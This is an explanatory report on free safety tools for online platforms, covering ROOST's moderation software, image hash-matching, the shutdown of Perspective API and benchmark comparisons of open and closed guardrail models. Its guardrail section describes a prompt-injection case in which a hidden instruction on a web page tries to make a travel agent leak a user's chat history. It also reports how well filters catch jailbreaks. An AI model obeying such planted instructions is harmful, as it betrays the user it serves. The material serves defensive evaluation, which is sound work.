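
Downloads and copies of the tools have been modest. The download page for the larger of OpenAI's models, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, showed 5,595 downloads in a month in mid-2026. This is a poor count of users, because one platform can download a model many times and one download can protect millions of people. According to ROOST, outsiders had made 47 copies of Osprey's code and 31 of Coop's on the code-sharing site GitHub by late June 2026. Some outsiders have also improved the tools. Mashbean Huang wrote a guide to Coop in Traditional Chinese, and Discord now runs a version of Osprey that includes other people's changes. These contributions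 are consistent with the argument for outside scrutiny and adaptation, though on a small scale.

Early versions of Coop needed 20 gigabytes of memory, which was too much for many small teams. ROOST has since cut the requirement to about eight. Alex Garnett, who works at Bluesky and installed the new version, estimated that a suitable server would cost around $10 a month. However, he found no ready-made way to send a platform's posts into Coop, so each adopter still had to write code for this. He also observed that two-person teams launching a new social app do not work on moderation first.

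The smallest platforms have barely started. Many of them belong to the fediverse, a network of thousands of independent sites that exchange posts and are often run by volunteers. In *T&S Across the Fediverse*, Blaede (2026) reports that two of about thirty people at a fediverse conference raised their hands when he asked whether they were familiar with trust and safety, the industry's name for this work. Several fediverse platforms planned to connect to ROOST's tools, but Blaede, who manages ROOST's open-source community, doubts that every server should run the whole system. He suggests that servers with one user or a few friends could instead sign up with a shared safety provider. Hosting companies did something similar when they switched on Let's Encrypt's certificates for their customers.

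A month after the launch, Khan (2025) warned in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* that small developers and nonprofits might lack the expertise to adapt the tools, and proposed training, grants or dedicated technical support. The evidence so far supports her warning. Free release has helped platforms that have engineers, including at least one small platform, but has done much less for those without them.

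### Open code and restricted lists

If the reported message contains a picture, the forum may need to check whether it is a known image of child sexual abuse. Matching software turns the picture into a short string of numbers, called a hash or fingerprint, and compares it with the fingerprints of images that specialists have already identified. PhotoDNA and PDQ, the two best-known systems for pictures, produce fingerprints that stay similar when somebody resizes or recompresses the image, whereas an ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if one pixel changes.

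Microsoft co-developed PhotoDNA and began sharing it in 2009. It offers the cloud version free to "qualified organizations" that pass a check by an outside vetting service, according to *Organizations, Businesses & Non-Profits*. Under the terms of use, Microsoft has sole discretion over who gets access and may audit how they use it. The terms also say that Microsoft tells the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material, how many of their images matched.

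Facebook, now Meta, announced the open-source release of its photo-matching software PDQ and a counterpart for video in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019). In 2022 Meta added Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, free software that runs the matching and acts on the results, and said it would be especially useful to smaller companies. ROOST now helps maintain it and has connected it to Coop, so that a match goes directly to a moderator's queue.

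Microsoft's PhotoDNA cloud service may protect a small platform better than PDQ, even though PDQ is more open. A platform that qualifies for the PhotoDNA service can check its images against known material immediately. A platform that downloads PDQ can't do this until somebody supplies a list of known material.

The code can be public because it only shows how the comparison works. A public list would let offenders check in private which of their images platforms can recognise, and share only the others. A hosted service keeps the list out of users' hands, but it still needs some vetting, because an offender who could query it anonymously would learn the same thing. Caution is also needed because anyone who runs a matching system will find illegal images and must handle them lawfully. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which keeps one of the main lists in Britain, points out in *New pilot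 shows way for smaller platforms to play big part* that small platforms may lack the infrastructure or capacity to look after sensitive data.

The restrictions keep people out or slow them down. In a guide for volunteers who run fediverse servers, the nonprofit IFTAS calls the detection services "heavily restricted" and warns that operators will need to sign legal agreements. *Stop Reinventing in Isolation*, by Blaede and Bertucio, lists lengthy application and approval processes among the obstacles for small platforms. Neither source gives figures for refusals or waiting times, so the size of the problem is unclear.

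IFTAS tried to solve this problem by doing the matching for small servers. Its *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) describes a 26-week pilot with eight services that had a combined 30,000 or so active accounts. The system checked 1.86 million images and other files. After human review, IFTAS sent NCMEC 53 reports about 80 files, or about four files for every 100,000 checked. The best lists came from child-protection charities, and platforms cannot get these just by paying. Lists from commercial suppliers worked far less well and produced most of the few false matches.

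The pilot's figures also help explain why tiny servers might share a service. If the same rate held everywhere, a server with 100 active users would find one such file about every two years. That is hardly enough to justify setting up a matching system, training someone to review the results and getting the NCMEC credentials that ROOST says Coop needs before it can file reports. But a thousand servers that size would together find more than 500 files a year.

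Access has become easier in some cases. In July 2025 the IWF announced Image Intercept, a matching tool for small companies with limited technical resources. IFTAS welcomed it in *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025), but was still looking into whether volunteer servers would qualify, what they would pay and whether it would work with their software. Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for other sites, scans its customers' images for free. It no longer requires NCMEC credentials, a condition that in practice excluded anyone outside the United States. Sites that use Cloudflare can now benefit from a restricted list without holding it themselves.

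Matching finds only images that somebody has already identified. ROOST calls detecting new ones an urgent need and is looking for partners to work on it. Small platforms currently have few ways to judge how accurate the existing detection tools are, and ROOST launched a study of their accuracy in November 2026.

### If the money stops

Much of ROOST's funding comes from large technology companies, and a Discord executive chairs its board. A funder would find it hard to impose its own moderation policy through Osprey or Coop, because platforms write their own rules and can read the code. Funders may still influence which tools ROOST builds, but the more serious risk for users is that the companies lose interest in supporting it.

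Platforms that run their own copies of ROOST's tools would not lose them overnight, unlike Smyte's customers and, when it closes, users of Google's Perspective API. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* promises that gpt-oss-safeguard "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". That is true of the published weights, but the promise does not cover maintenance. For example, Coop has to send reports in the form that NCMEC's systems accept, so a change at NCMEC could stop an unmaintained copy from filing them. As of May 2026, ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team, and its plans for later features depend on continued funding.

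Osprey would probably survive a loss of funding best, because Discord uses it every day and would have to maintain its own copy anyway. Coop has fewer large users that could do the same. Musubi has a commercial reason to keep Coop working, but OpenSSL's customers also paid for services, and little of that money went to general maintenance. If OpenAI declined to update gpt-oss-safeguard, its users could still revise their policies to cover new scams or switch to another open model, such as Mistral's Shieldstral or Musubi's PolicyLM, both of which ROOST now promotes.

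Shared services are much more fragile. IFTAS ran out of money in 2025 and closed its matching service and most of its other work, according to Fediverse Report. It kept the code in case it could start again, but the eight services lost their scanning. The smallest platforms need shared services most because they cannot run the tools themselves. If ROOST's funders left, a platform with engineers could keep using the code it already had, but a volunteer server that relied on a donor-funded provider could lose its protection as soon as the provider stopped paying for computers and reviewers.

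## Perspective API: a free service that its owner is closing

Perspective API is a free service that scores comments for toxicity on its owner's servers. Jigsaw, a unit of Google that works on online threats, launched it in 2017 and will shut it down on 31 December 2026. Unlike IFTAS, Google could afford to keep its service going, but Jigsaw wants to work on other things.

A website's software sends Perspective a comment and gets back a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. Separate scores cover threats, insults, profanity and attacks on someone's identity. The website decides how to use the scores. Discourse, a company that makes forum software, offered a plugin that could, for example, ask authors to reconsider a post scoring above 0.85 and send any post scoring above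 0.9 to a moderator.

### How it spread

By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Its users included The New York Times, Le Monde, El País and the gaming platform FACEIT, which credited it with a 20% fall in toxic messages. The Portuguese publisher Cofina said it needed 60% less human moderation. In a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users who got a warning changed their comment, but that figure doesn't measure how many improved it. Another company, OpenWeb, found that 44.7% of commenters who edited their text had replaced or removed offensive words and 7.6% had rewritten the whole comment.

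These figures come from Jigsaw's own press release, but there is more independent evidence from the New York Times. Its moderators used to read every comment before publication, so the newspaper opened only about a tenth of its articles to comments. Jigsaw then trained a model on the moderators' past decisions to estimate how likely they were to reject each new comment. This let them check samples of comments with similar scores instead of reading every one. *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan, 2026) compared 12 months before the change with 12 matching months after it. The share of articles open to comments rose from about 12% to 27% for contentious social issues and from 9% to 25% for everything else. The published comments were about as good as before.

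The study has no comparison newspaper, so other changes at the Times may explain part of the rise. It also measured the comments' quality with Jigsaw's classifiers, though two people checked a sample of 200. The gain was much smaller than the Times had planned. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times, with a little help from automation, is aiming* reported in 2017 that the target was 80% of articles by the end of that year. Even so, the number of articles open to comments more than doubled without an obvious loss of civility.

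*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons for the service's success. It was free, while some competing tools charged for every item. Websites had to apply for access, and Jigsaw never made its criteria clear, but those it accepted got answers in a tenth of a second and could ask for a larger quota. The software took plain text and eventually covered 18 languages. Jigsaw published more documentation than most commercial providers, and Google's name and the Times's use of the tool made it look trustworthy. The timing also helped, because a 2017 German law required platforms to remove clearly illegal posts.

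Later, people chose Perspective because others already had. Once the best-known tests of language models used it, researchers had to use it too if they wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. A tool can stay in use this way even if a more accurate one appears.

### What researchers used it for

Hartmann and colleagues searched three academic databases, screened the results and followed citations. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and sorted them by what the researchers did with it.

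| Use of Perspective | Papers | What its mistakes would distort |
|---|---|---|
| A baseline for judging other classifiers | 83 | The comparison between classifiers |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 | The models' safety scores |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 | Findings about how people behave |
| Filtering text before training a model | 29 | What the model can learn |
| None: the paper criticises Perspective | 18 | |

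Many of these papers used the tool for more than it could do. Some, for instance, used the toxicity score to measure political incivility, which is different from toxicity. When other researchers compared the scores with human judgements of tweets by members of the US Congress, the best F1 score at any cut-off was 0.33 out of 1.

Outsiders could also measure Perspective's biases but not explain them. One team found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Other studies found that the tool flagged African-American English too often. The biases might have come from the people who labelled the training examples, their instructions or the text they saw, but Jigsaw had not documented the labelling well enough for anyone to tell.

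The damage was worse where Perspective was used both to filter training data and to test the resulting models. Several companies removed text it flagged, and researchers then used it to grade their models. If Perspective mistakes a dialect for abuse, the filter removes text in that dialect and the model then scores better for not using it, so neither step would reveal the mistake.

Perspective may look worse than its rivals partly because Jigsaw was more open about it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has comparable evidence about closed competitors. They also cite a test on real tweets in which Perspective did very poorly at finding hate speech but still beat the academic models.

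### Scores that changed without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, sometimes without announcing it. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect by rescoring old text with the service.

Pozzobon and colleagues began with RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its makers had cut each sentence in two and scored both halves with Perspective before September 2020. To test a language model, researchers give it the first half, called the prompt, and have Perspective score the model's continuation. In February 2023 Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same sentences, unchanged. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the usual cut-off for "toxic", had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They describe this as a 49% drop, but the two counts give 46%.

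This matters when someone compares a new score with an old one. A method for making models less toxic could appear to beat earlier ones merely because Perspective had started giving the same text lower toxicity scores. One method, published only months before the study, had a worst-case toxicity of 33.2% in its original paper and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output.

HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models, had the same problem. It scored each model's output once, when the model was added, and kept that score. In April 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output of all 37 models. The share scored as toxic changed for only 13 of them, but there were 24 changes of rank, because a model with an unchanged score still moves when another one passes it. An older OpenAI model, text-curie-001, climbed from 35th to 23rd when its share fell from 10.7%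 to 9.0%. The least toxic models hardly moved, so the old ranking was still a fair guide to which models were safest, although HELM was only about six months old at the time.

Retraining would also have affected forums. When RealToxicityPrompts came out, 25,000 of its full sentences scored 0.75 or more, but only about 5,200 did in 2023. A forum with its cut-off at 0.75 would have flagged roughly a fifth as many of those sentences in 2023, without changing any settings. The lower scores may well have been right, for example if the newer model had learned to ignore friendly swearing, but the rescoring doesn't show whether they were.

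Moderators need the filter to be updated to catch new slurs, but researchers need it to stay the same. Jigsaw could have met both needs by numbering its versions and keeping the old ones available.

### The closure and the replacements

Jigsaw told users about the closure in an email to what it called "thousands of partners". *Add Perspective API*, a GitHub thread (qixils, 2026), reproduced the email on 8 January. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service runs until the end of the year, Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas in February, and it offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate toxicity service. Users have had almost a year to prepare, far more than the half-hour that Twitter gave Smyte's customers.

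Replacing Perspective looks cheap for many forums. Discourse is directing its customers to a feature that uses a small language model to evaluate posts, which it says is very cheap and included in every hosting plan. Even its free plan includes a language model that the company hosts, according to Discourse's *Current Projects* (2026). However, one administrator wrote in the plugin's support thread that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community, which left Perspective as their only toxicity tool. Someone replied that this model was several versions out of date.

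A forum that pays for a language model itself would spend about $5 a month to check 10,000 posts, and a publisher would spend about $530 to check a million comments. These estimates assume that each check includes a 500-token policy and a 150-token post, and that the model returns a ten-token verdict. Discourse lists OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini at $0.75 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, so each check costs about $0.0005. At Perspective's peak of 500 million requests a day, the bill would be about $266,000 a day, so the largest sites still have good reason to run a small classifier first. A model that writes out its reasoning would cost more.

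At least one vendor offers a closer substitute. ExtraLenses' *Perspective API shuts down December 31, 2026* advertises software that accepts the same requests as Perspective but runs on the customer's own machines. ExtraLenses warns that hosted services can bring unexpected per-comment bills and a new dependence on a vendor. The advertisement gives little information about how well the product works.

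Little is publicly known about what the big publishers will use instead of Perspective. The Times is in a better position than most because it could train another model on more than 16 million decisions by its own moderators, an archive that a small forum does not have.

Researchers have the hardest problem, because no new tool can reproduce Perspective's scores. Before the closure, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through the service and published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text. Researchers can use these to compare a new classifier with Perspective, but nobody will be able to get Perspective scores for new text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that future work use human labels where possible, or open-weight models with clear version numbers.

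### Would an open model have been better?

Perspective reached so many sites largely because it was free, and they are losing it because they never had copies of the scoring models. Jigsaw called the service "open source" in 2021 and published datasets, research and some code, as Jigsaw's *Research* describes, but it kept the models on its servers.

If Jigsaw had released the models, forums with engineers could have run them themselves. Forums without engineers might have benefited too, because another company could have hosted the models and handled the same requests. Existing plugins would then have needed little more than a new server address. Trolls could have studied the models to find wordings that got past them, but they could already do this by posting comments and seeing which ones were not blocked.

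However, the released models would also have aged, as Detoxify has. Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative, and the company Unitary trained it on data from Jigsaw's public competitions. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of detoxify*, its makers last updated the model's weights more than four years ago. The code changed as recently as January 2026, but code changes don't train the model to recognize new insults. Detoxify also covers only seven languages.

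It had other problems besides its age. Discourse built a toxicity filter on Unitary's models and found that it suited companies with no tolerance for rudeness but flagged far too much on more relaxed forums. Administrators could adjust the threshold for flagging but couldn't set rules for what their community allowed. Discourse eventually removed the filter, citing poor performance among other reasons, and told its users to switch to language models.

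That supports Jigsaw's claim that a separate toxicity service is no longer needed. Willner (2026) makes the fullest case for it in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. He describes building a filter for requests to undress real people in about an hour, and says that an operator can correct its mistakes by revising the written policy. He also says that CoPE, an open nine-billion-parameter model, matches OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at this kind of labelling. Willner's company sells a product based on CoPE, and he had not yet tried the new filter on a second set of examples. His main point is still convincing, because a current language model can read the whole exchange along with the forum's rules, while Perspective judged each comment without its context and, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite, read only the first 501 characters.

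Language models therefore make this closure much less harmful than it would have been in 2020. Open ones such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also go out of date more slowly, because a forum can add a new slur to its policy even if the weights never change. But language models are more work for administrators, who have to write that policy, whereas Perspective needed only a cut-off score.

Forums that move to another free hosted model will still depend on its owner, who may retrain it without notice, as Jigsaw did, or drop it from the free plan. Discourse's *Three ways to deploy AI in community platforms and why choice matters* (2026) argues for keeping the AI separate from the rest of the forum software so that operators can replace the model. This seems a sensible precaution even for forums that never intend to run their own model. A closure would then be only an inconvenience, provided that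 an affordable replacement exists and the forum has somebody to make the switch.

### Ten requirements, and why nobody built a replacement

Researchers can't switch tools so easily, because their results have to remain comparable. Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor. Five are technical: numbered versions, a clear statement of what the tool measures, the ability to account for who is speaking to whom, scores that reflect how much people disagree, and separate accuracy figures for every language. The other five concern how it is run: independence from any vendor, open weights and training data, a say for the communities affected, regular outside audits, and funding that would survive the loss of any single donor.

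They find that no existing classifier meets even the first two requirements together. OpenAI's free moderation service has a fixed list of categories, and OpenAI may change the service without renaming it. Open guardrail models such as Meta's Llama Guard let users supply their own definition of harm, but people rarely record which version of the instructions produced which result. Some of the requirements also conflict. A tool that considers who is speaking needs more personal data, which makes it harder to publish everything.

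In their view, researchers had the skills to build a replacement but lacked the incentive. Universities and conferences reward new findings, and treat labelling data or maintaining a shared tool as service work that does little for a career. This is plausible, but they argue it from experience and did not test it. Perspective being free probably discouraged rivals as well, since few funders will pay for something Google gives away.

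Handing the service over to another organisation might have avoided the problem. In 2022 Meta transferred Dynabench, its platform for testing AI models, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to do something similar, or at least to release the models and the instructions it gave its data labellers. A new host would still have to pay to retrain the models as language changes, and Hartmann and colleagues have not worked out how much that would cost. They note that research grants usually run out long before such a tool stops needing maintenance.

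## Guardrail models: how free and paid filters compare in tests

Websites leaving Perspective and companies that build chatbots can choose from dozens of guardrail models. If the paid ones caught much more harm, organisations that couldn't afford them would be less safe. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) ran the same tests on 33 systems from 17 developers in *BELLS-O*. On ordinary harmful requests, the best free filters did at least as well as the closed ones.

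### Before and after the model

A chatbot can have an input filter for users' messages and an output filter for the model's answers. Someone trying to forge a payslip may get past the input filter by wording the request innocently, but the output filter can still block the answer because the answer will describe a forgery.

Filtering both requests and answers catches more harmful exchanges than filtering only one, but the gain is smaller than multiplying the miss rates suggests. The best free guardrail in BELLS-O missed 5.1% of harmful requests and 4.2% of harmful answers. If those misses were unrelated, only about 0.2% of harmful exchanges would get past both checks. But they are related, since the guardrail did worse than its own average on academic dishonesty and self-harm in both tests. A second check also adds false alarms and delay.

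AI agents need more checks, because they read web pages and emails as well as their users' messages. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which is called prompt injection. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of filters that Meta uses itself and gives away as open source. In one example, a travel-planning agent opens a review page containing a hidden instruction to send the user's chat history to a stranger. A small classifier called Prompt Guard 2 scans the page and discards it if it detects the attack. If the classifier misses it, a larger model called AlignmentCheck should detect that the agent is no longer planning a trip and stop the agent before it sends the chat history.

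Operators have to weigh a filter's detection rate against its false positives, delay and cost, since a filter could catch every harmful message by flagging everything. Lakera Guard, a commercial filter, caught 89.6% of the harmful requests in BELLS-O and wrongly flagged 20.3% of the harmless ones. On a website that receives 10,000 messages a day, 20 of them harmful, it would catch about 18 of the harmful messages and flag about 2,000 harmless ones. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba, would catch about 19. It flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in the test, but with so small a sample, its true false-positive rate could still be 1.3%, which would mean about 130 false alarms a day.

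Delay matters most for agents, which may need a check at every step. Over 20 steps, Qwen3Guard would add about 4 seconds, not counting network time, and OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 would add about 21 seconds.

### How BELLS-O tested the filters

Earlier comparisons often left out cost and delay, and some came from vendors. One vendor, Guardrails AI, publishes an index in which its own products lead most categories. Waibl and colleagues do not sell guardrails, and the UK AI Security Institute supported their work with a grant.

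The researchers assembled 100 harmful requests in each of 11 categories, such as hate speech, privacy and self-harm, and added 300 harmless ones. For most categories, they wrote 30 requests, took 40 from existing datasets and had an uncensored language model generate 30. Two of them approved every request. A second set, for testing output filters, pairs 1,000 harmful and 300 harmless requests with answers. The researchers restrict access to the datasets, which contain harmful answers.

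In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of harmful requests, far more than any other system. Some of those requests had been generated by an uncensored Mistral model, and Waibl and colleagues think the filter's score was inflated because it was responding to that model's style. After they had a different model rephrase the generated requests, the Mistral filter's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely changed.

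The jailbreak tests used 720 requests disguised in 13 ways, which gave 6,406 prompts. They also used 9,069 prompts built with a larger library of disguises, along with two public collections. Some of the disguised requests are harmless, and flagging one of those counts as a false positive. Two other public collections test prompt injection.

Specialised guardrails received each text in the format their makers intended. General language models got only a short question about whether the text was harmful, which put some of them at a disadvantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was 10 points more accurate with longer instructions. Nearly all the content-moderation requests are short, in English, and either clearly harmful or clearly harmless, so filters will probably make more mistakes on real messages.

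### Does paying buy better detection?

Waibl and colleagues compare specialised guardrails with general language models. This section regroups their results by access to compare filters that anyone can download with those that only their owners can run. For each kind, the table gives the system with the highest detection rate, followed by its false-positive rate.

| Kind of system | Harmful requests | Harmful answers | Jailbreaks | Prompt injection |
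|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight guardrails | Qwen3Guard 8B: 94.9%, 0% | Qwen3Guard 8B: 95.8%, 0% | PIGuard: 72.7%, 58.5% | PIGuard: 92.1%, 0.3% |
| Open-weight general models | gpt-oss-120b: 93.5%, 0.3% | Ministral 3B: 96.1%, 6.9% | gpt-oss-120b: 88.2%, 14.7% | gpt-oss-120b: 69.2%, 2.6% |
| Closed guardrails | Lakera Guard: 89.6%, 20.3% | Lakera Guard: 93.9%, 14.0% | Lakera Guard: 95.3%, 81.9% | Lakera Guard: 95.6%, 14.4% |
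| Closed general models | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 92.1%, 0.9% | GPT-5.2: 95.4%, 0% | GPT-5.2: 90.5%, 15.9% | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 68.6%, 3.8% |

Closed systems had no advantage in detecting harmful requests or answers. Three systems tied for first on requests, with no statistically significant difference between them, and anyone can download all three. Five tied for first on answers, and only one of them, GPT-5.2, is closed. Qwen3Guard's score depends partly on a strict setting that counts "controversial" content as harmful. On the looser setting, it caught 82.3% of harmful requests.

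The other two closed guardrails did much worse than Lakera Guard. OpenAI's free moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful requests, and Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety caught 52.9% in a single run. Azure caught at least 90% of the requests involving hate speech, sexual content or self-harm, but only 13% of those that threatened someone's privacy and 7% of those about cyberattacks. It might be good enough for a forum worried mainly about abuse, but it would not be for a bank.

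Waibl and colleagues used Lakera Guard's free tier and could not get access to two other commercial products. Their results are therefore weak evidence about paid filters, and they show little about what a large customer gets from a negotiated contract, which might include a filter tuned to its own traffic.

A second benchmark, *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), fills some of the gap. It tested 19 guardrails on examples derived from more than 150 real policies, in fields such as finance, law and education. The commercial filters from Microsoft and Amazon scored below the best open-weight model in every field. On finance, IBM's free Granite Guardian 3B had an F1 score of 90.4 out of 100, compared with 64.1 for Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail and zero for Microsoft's filter. Two of the benchmark's researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI security company, so it is less independent than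 BELLS-O, but its overall finding is similar.

Users lose more protection by choosing the wrong free filter than by choosing a free filter over a paid one. In BELLS-O, Google's ShieldGemma 2B caught only 18.3% of harmful requests. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4%, which means it missed nearly six times as many as Qwen3Guard. Yet newcomers are likely to find the Llama Guard family first. According to *SingGuard-NSFA*, a Help Net Security news report about a newer filter, Llama Guard 3 is the most widely downloaded content-safety model.

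A newer version of a filter can also perform worse than an older one. On examples based on the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, Kang and colleagues measured an F1 score of 64.4 for Llama Guard 2 and 6.0 for Llama Guard 4. A small organisation with nobody to run such tests depends on independent researchers to publish their results.

Jailbreaks are the one area where a closed system kept a small lead. GPT-5.2 caught 2.3 percentage points more of them than gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, with about as many false positives. It also cost almost eight times as much, at $1.05 per 1,000 prompts against $0.14. The specialised detectors, both free and paid, did much worse because they reacted to the way jailbreaks disguise a request, and so flagged many harmless requests written in the same way. Lakera Guard flagged 81.9% of these harmless requests. That is a poor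 result for a filter meant to judge whether a request is harmful, although its ordinary customers would rarely see such a rate, since few people disguise a harmless question, and some operators may want to block anyone who tries.

Lakera Guard and the free PIGuard performed best on prompt injection. Lakera Guard had a slightly higher detection rate, but the difference was not statistically significant, and it had far more false positives. General models did worse than both, but Waibl and colleagues had asked them about harm rather than hidden instructions. Asking about hidden instructions might narrow the gap.

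Free guardrails looked much weaker a year earlier. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested six general models and five specialised guardrails on BELLS, the previous version of the benchmark. All six general models scored better overall than the guardrails, with only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not. All the guardrails except Lakera Guard were open source. The best guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, ran on a general model, GPT-3.5. LLM Guard, from Protect AI, missed almost every plainly worded harmful request.

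In 2025, a company that could pay for GPT-4 probably had a better filter than one that relied on free guardrails. By 2026, that advantage had disappeared for plainly worded requests. The comparison over time is rough because the two benchmarks used different data and mostly different products.

The closed filters also changed while researchers were studying them. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run about six months earlier. Lakera Guard now caught 7.8 percentage points more of the harmful answers, but its false-positive rate on requests had risen from 16.0% to 20.3%. The vendor had most likely updated it. GPT-5.2 caught 4.3 points fewer of the harmful requests, even though the researchers had asked for the same dated version. They could not identify why. xAI had withdrawn one of the models. Perspective's users also saw scores shift without notice, a problem that a downloaded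 filter avoids.

### What a free filter costs to run

Whether a free filter is cheap to run depends mostly on how many messages it checks. Suppose a small charity's chatbot receives 1,000 messages a day, a large platform receives 5 million, and both check only incoming messages. The following monthly costs use the prices and speeds in BELLS-O.

| Option | Charity, 1,000 messages a day | Platform, 5 million messages a day |
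|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B on rented graphics processors | $1,080 | $2,160 |
| Ministral 3B, hosted by Mistral | $1 | $4,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b, hosted by another company | $2 | $9,600 |
| GPT-5.2, from OpenAI | $15 | $74,000 |
| Azure AI Content Safety, at list price | $23 | $114,000 |

The first row is based on an Nvidia A100 processor, assumed to cost $1.50 an hour and run all day. It can check about 8 million messages a day if it handles them in large batches. The platform therefore needs only one, but the table includes a second for busy hours. The charity pays for a whole processor that is idle almost all the time. Renting a processor becomes cheaper than paying for hosted gpt-oss-120b at about 560,000 messages a day.

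So the charity's cheapest good option is an open model run on another company's computers, rather than the free guardrail on a rented processor. Any company may host gpt-oss-120b, which keeps the price down and lets the charity move if its host closes the service. Filtering would cost $2 a month, so a year of it would cost less than an hour of a consultant's time.

The platform gains far more from open weights. By running Qwen3Guard itself, it saves more than $70,000 a month compared with GPT-5.2 and catches at least as many harmful requests. The actual saving is smaller, because the platform has to employ people to maintain the system, which the table leaves out, and could probably negotiate a discount from Microsoft or OpenAI. Even so, the free licence saves the most money for an organisation that could have afforded the paid alternative.

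These costs assume short messages and the one-sentence instruction from BELLS-O. A forum that sends several hundred words of its own rules with each message would pay several times as much for a general model. Checking the chatbot's answers as well would roughly double the cost, or more than double it, because answers tend to be longer than questions.

### Languages and local rules

A vendor has little reason to build a filter for a language with few paying customers. A free model could help speakers of that language if it already covers the language or if somebody can adapt it.

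Ant Group, a Chinese financial-technology company, released four free filters for agents in July 2026. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), its report on them, gives F1 scores of at least 94% for all four models in tests covering 133 languages. The company built those tests itself. The largest model scored 91.3% on a set that the company adapted from other researchers' data, in which all the non-English examples were machine-translated. The headline scores are averages, which could hide poor results in the smallest languages.

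In BELLS-O, Waibl and colleagues compared filters more directly by translating harmful requests into less widely used languages, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-5.2 caught 88.8% of them and the open gpt-oss-120b caught 87.4%, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. Lakera Guard caught 83.2% but flagged about a fifth of the harmless requests. PIGuard caught only 16.6%. Speakers of these languages can therefore get about equally good protection from free and closed models, but the free model that provides it is a large general one.

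Openness makes more difference when adapting a filter to local circumstances. Mozilla.ai, a company owned by the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, studied chatbots that answer asylum seekers' questions. Its article *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* gives the example of a chatbot that tells a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy. A general-purpose filter would not flag this advice, though following it could expose the refugee to arrest or deportation.

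*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes how Mozilla.ai developed rules for such cases. Native speakers scored chatbots' answers to refugees' questions in English, Farsi, Arabic, Kurdish and Pashto. The team then turned recurring mistakes, such as unsafe referrals and missing warnings, into written policies in English and Farsi. Guardrails that accept a custom policy can apply these policies directly.

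Guardrails given a written policy didn't always apply it consistently. Mozilla.ai had three chatbots answer 30 questions, each in English and in Farsi, then had three guardrails check the answers against the policy in one language or the other. The two versions of the policy meant the same thing, so the results should have matched. Scores from a guardrail called Glider differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, changed its result in 10% to 21% of cases. The third guardrail, FlowJudge, almost never changed its score by two points or more, but it was more lenient than the human reviewer, particularly on answers in Farsi.

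The study is small. It had one human reviewer, and it ran two of the guardrails only once because repeating them would have taken too much time and memory. Still, it is a useful warning to anyone who translates an English policy and expects the filter to behave as before. Pakzad adds that a filter that processes only text can't check whether a legal-aid group exists or a law is still in force. When 35 conference participants compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search, 90% of the verdicts stayed the same. In one of the other cases, a search exposed a factual error that the guardrail without tools had let through.

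Ant Group's researchers also attached small classifiers to Meta's Llama Guard 3, which Meta had not designed to protect agents. According to Help Net Security, this raised its F1 score by 17.6 points on the multilingual test of users' requests. The classifiers use the model's internal values, so a customer of a hosted filter could not have built them.

### The hardware barrier

An essay from the American think tank Brookings cites a survey of data scientists on the African platform Zindi. Only 1% had graphics processors on site, and 4% paid to use them over the internet. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online tools with tight limits. Sub-Saharan African countries also average 87 power cuts a year, which makes matters worse.

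The survey covers AI work in general, and some guardrails need far less computing power. Qwen3Guard has a version with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a tenth the size of the main one, which caught 92.7% of harmful requests in BELLS-O. A model of that size should fit on an ordinary laptop, although it would run slowly. Prices for rented processors also seem to have fallen. Brookings reports that $1,000 a month bought about two hours a day on an A100, but at the rate in BELLS-O it would buy about 22 hours a day.

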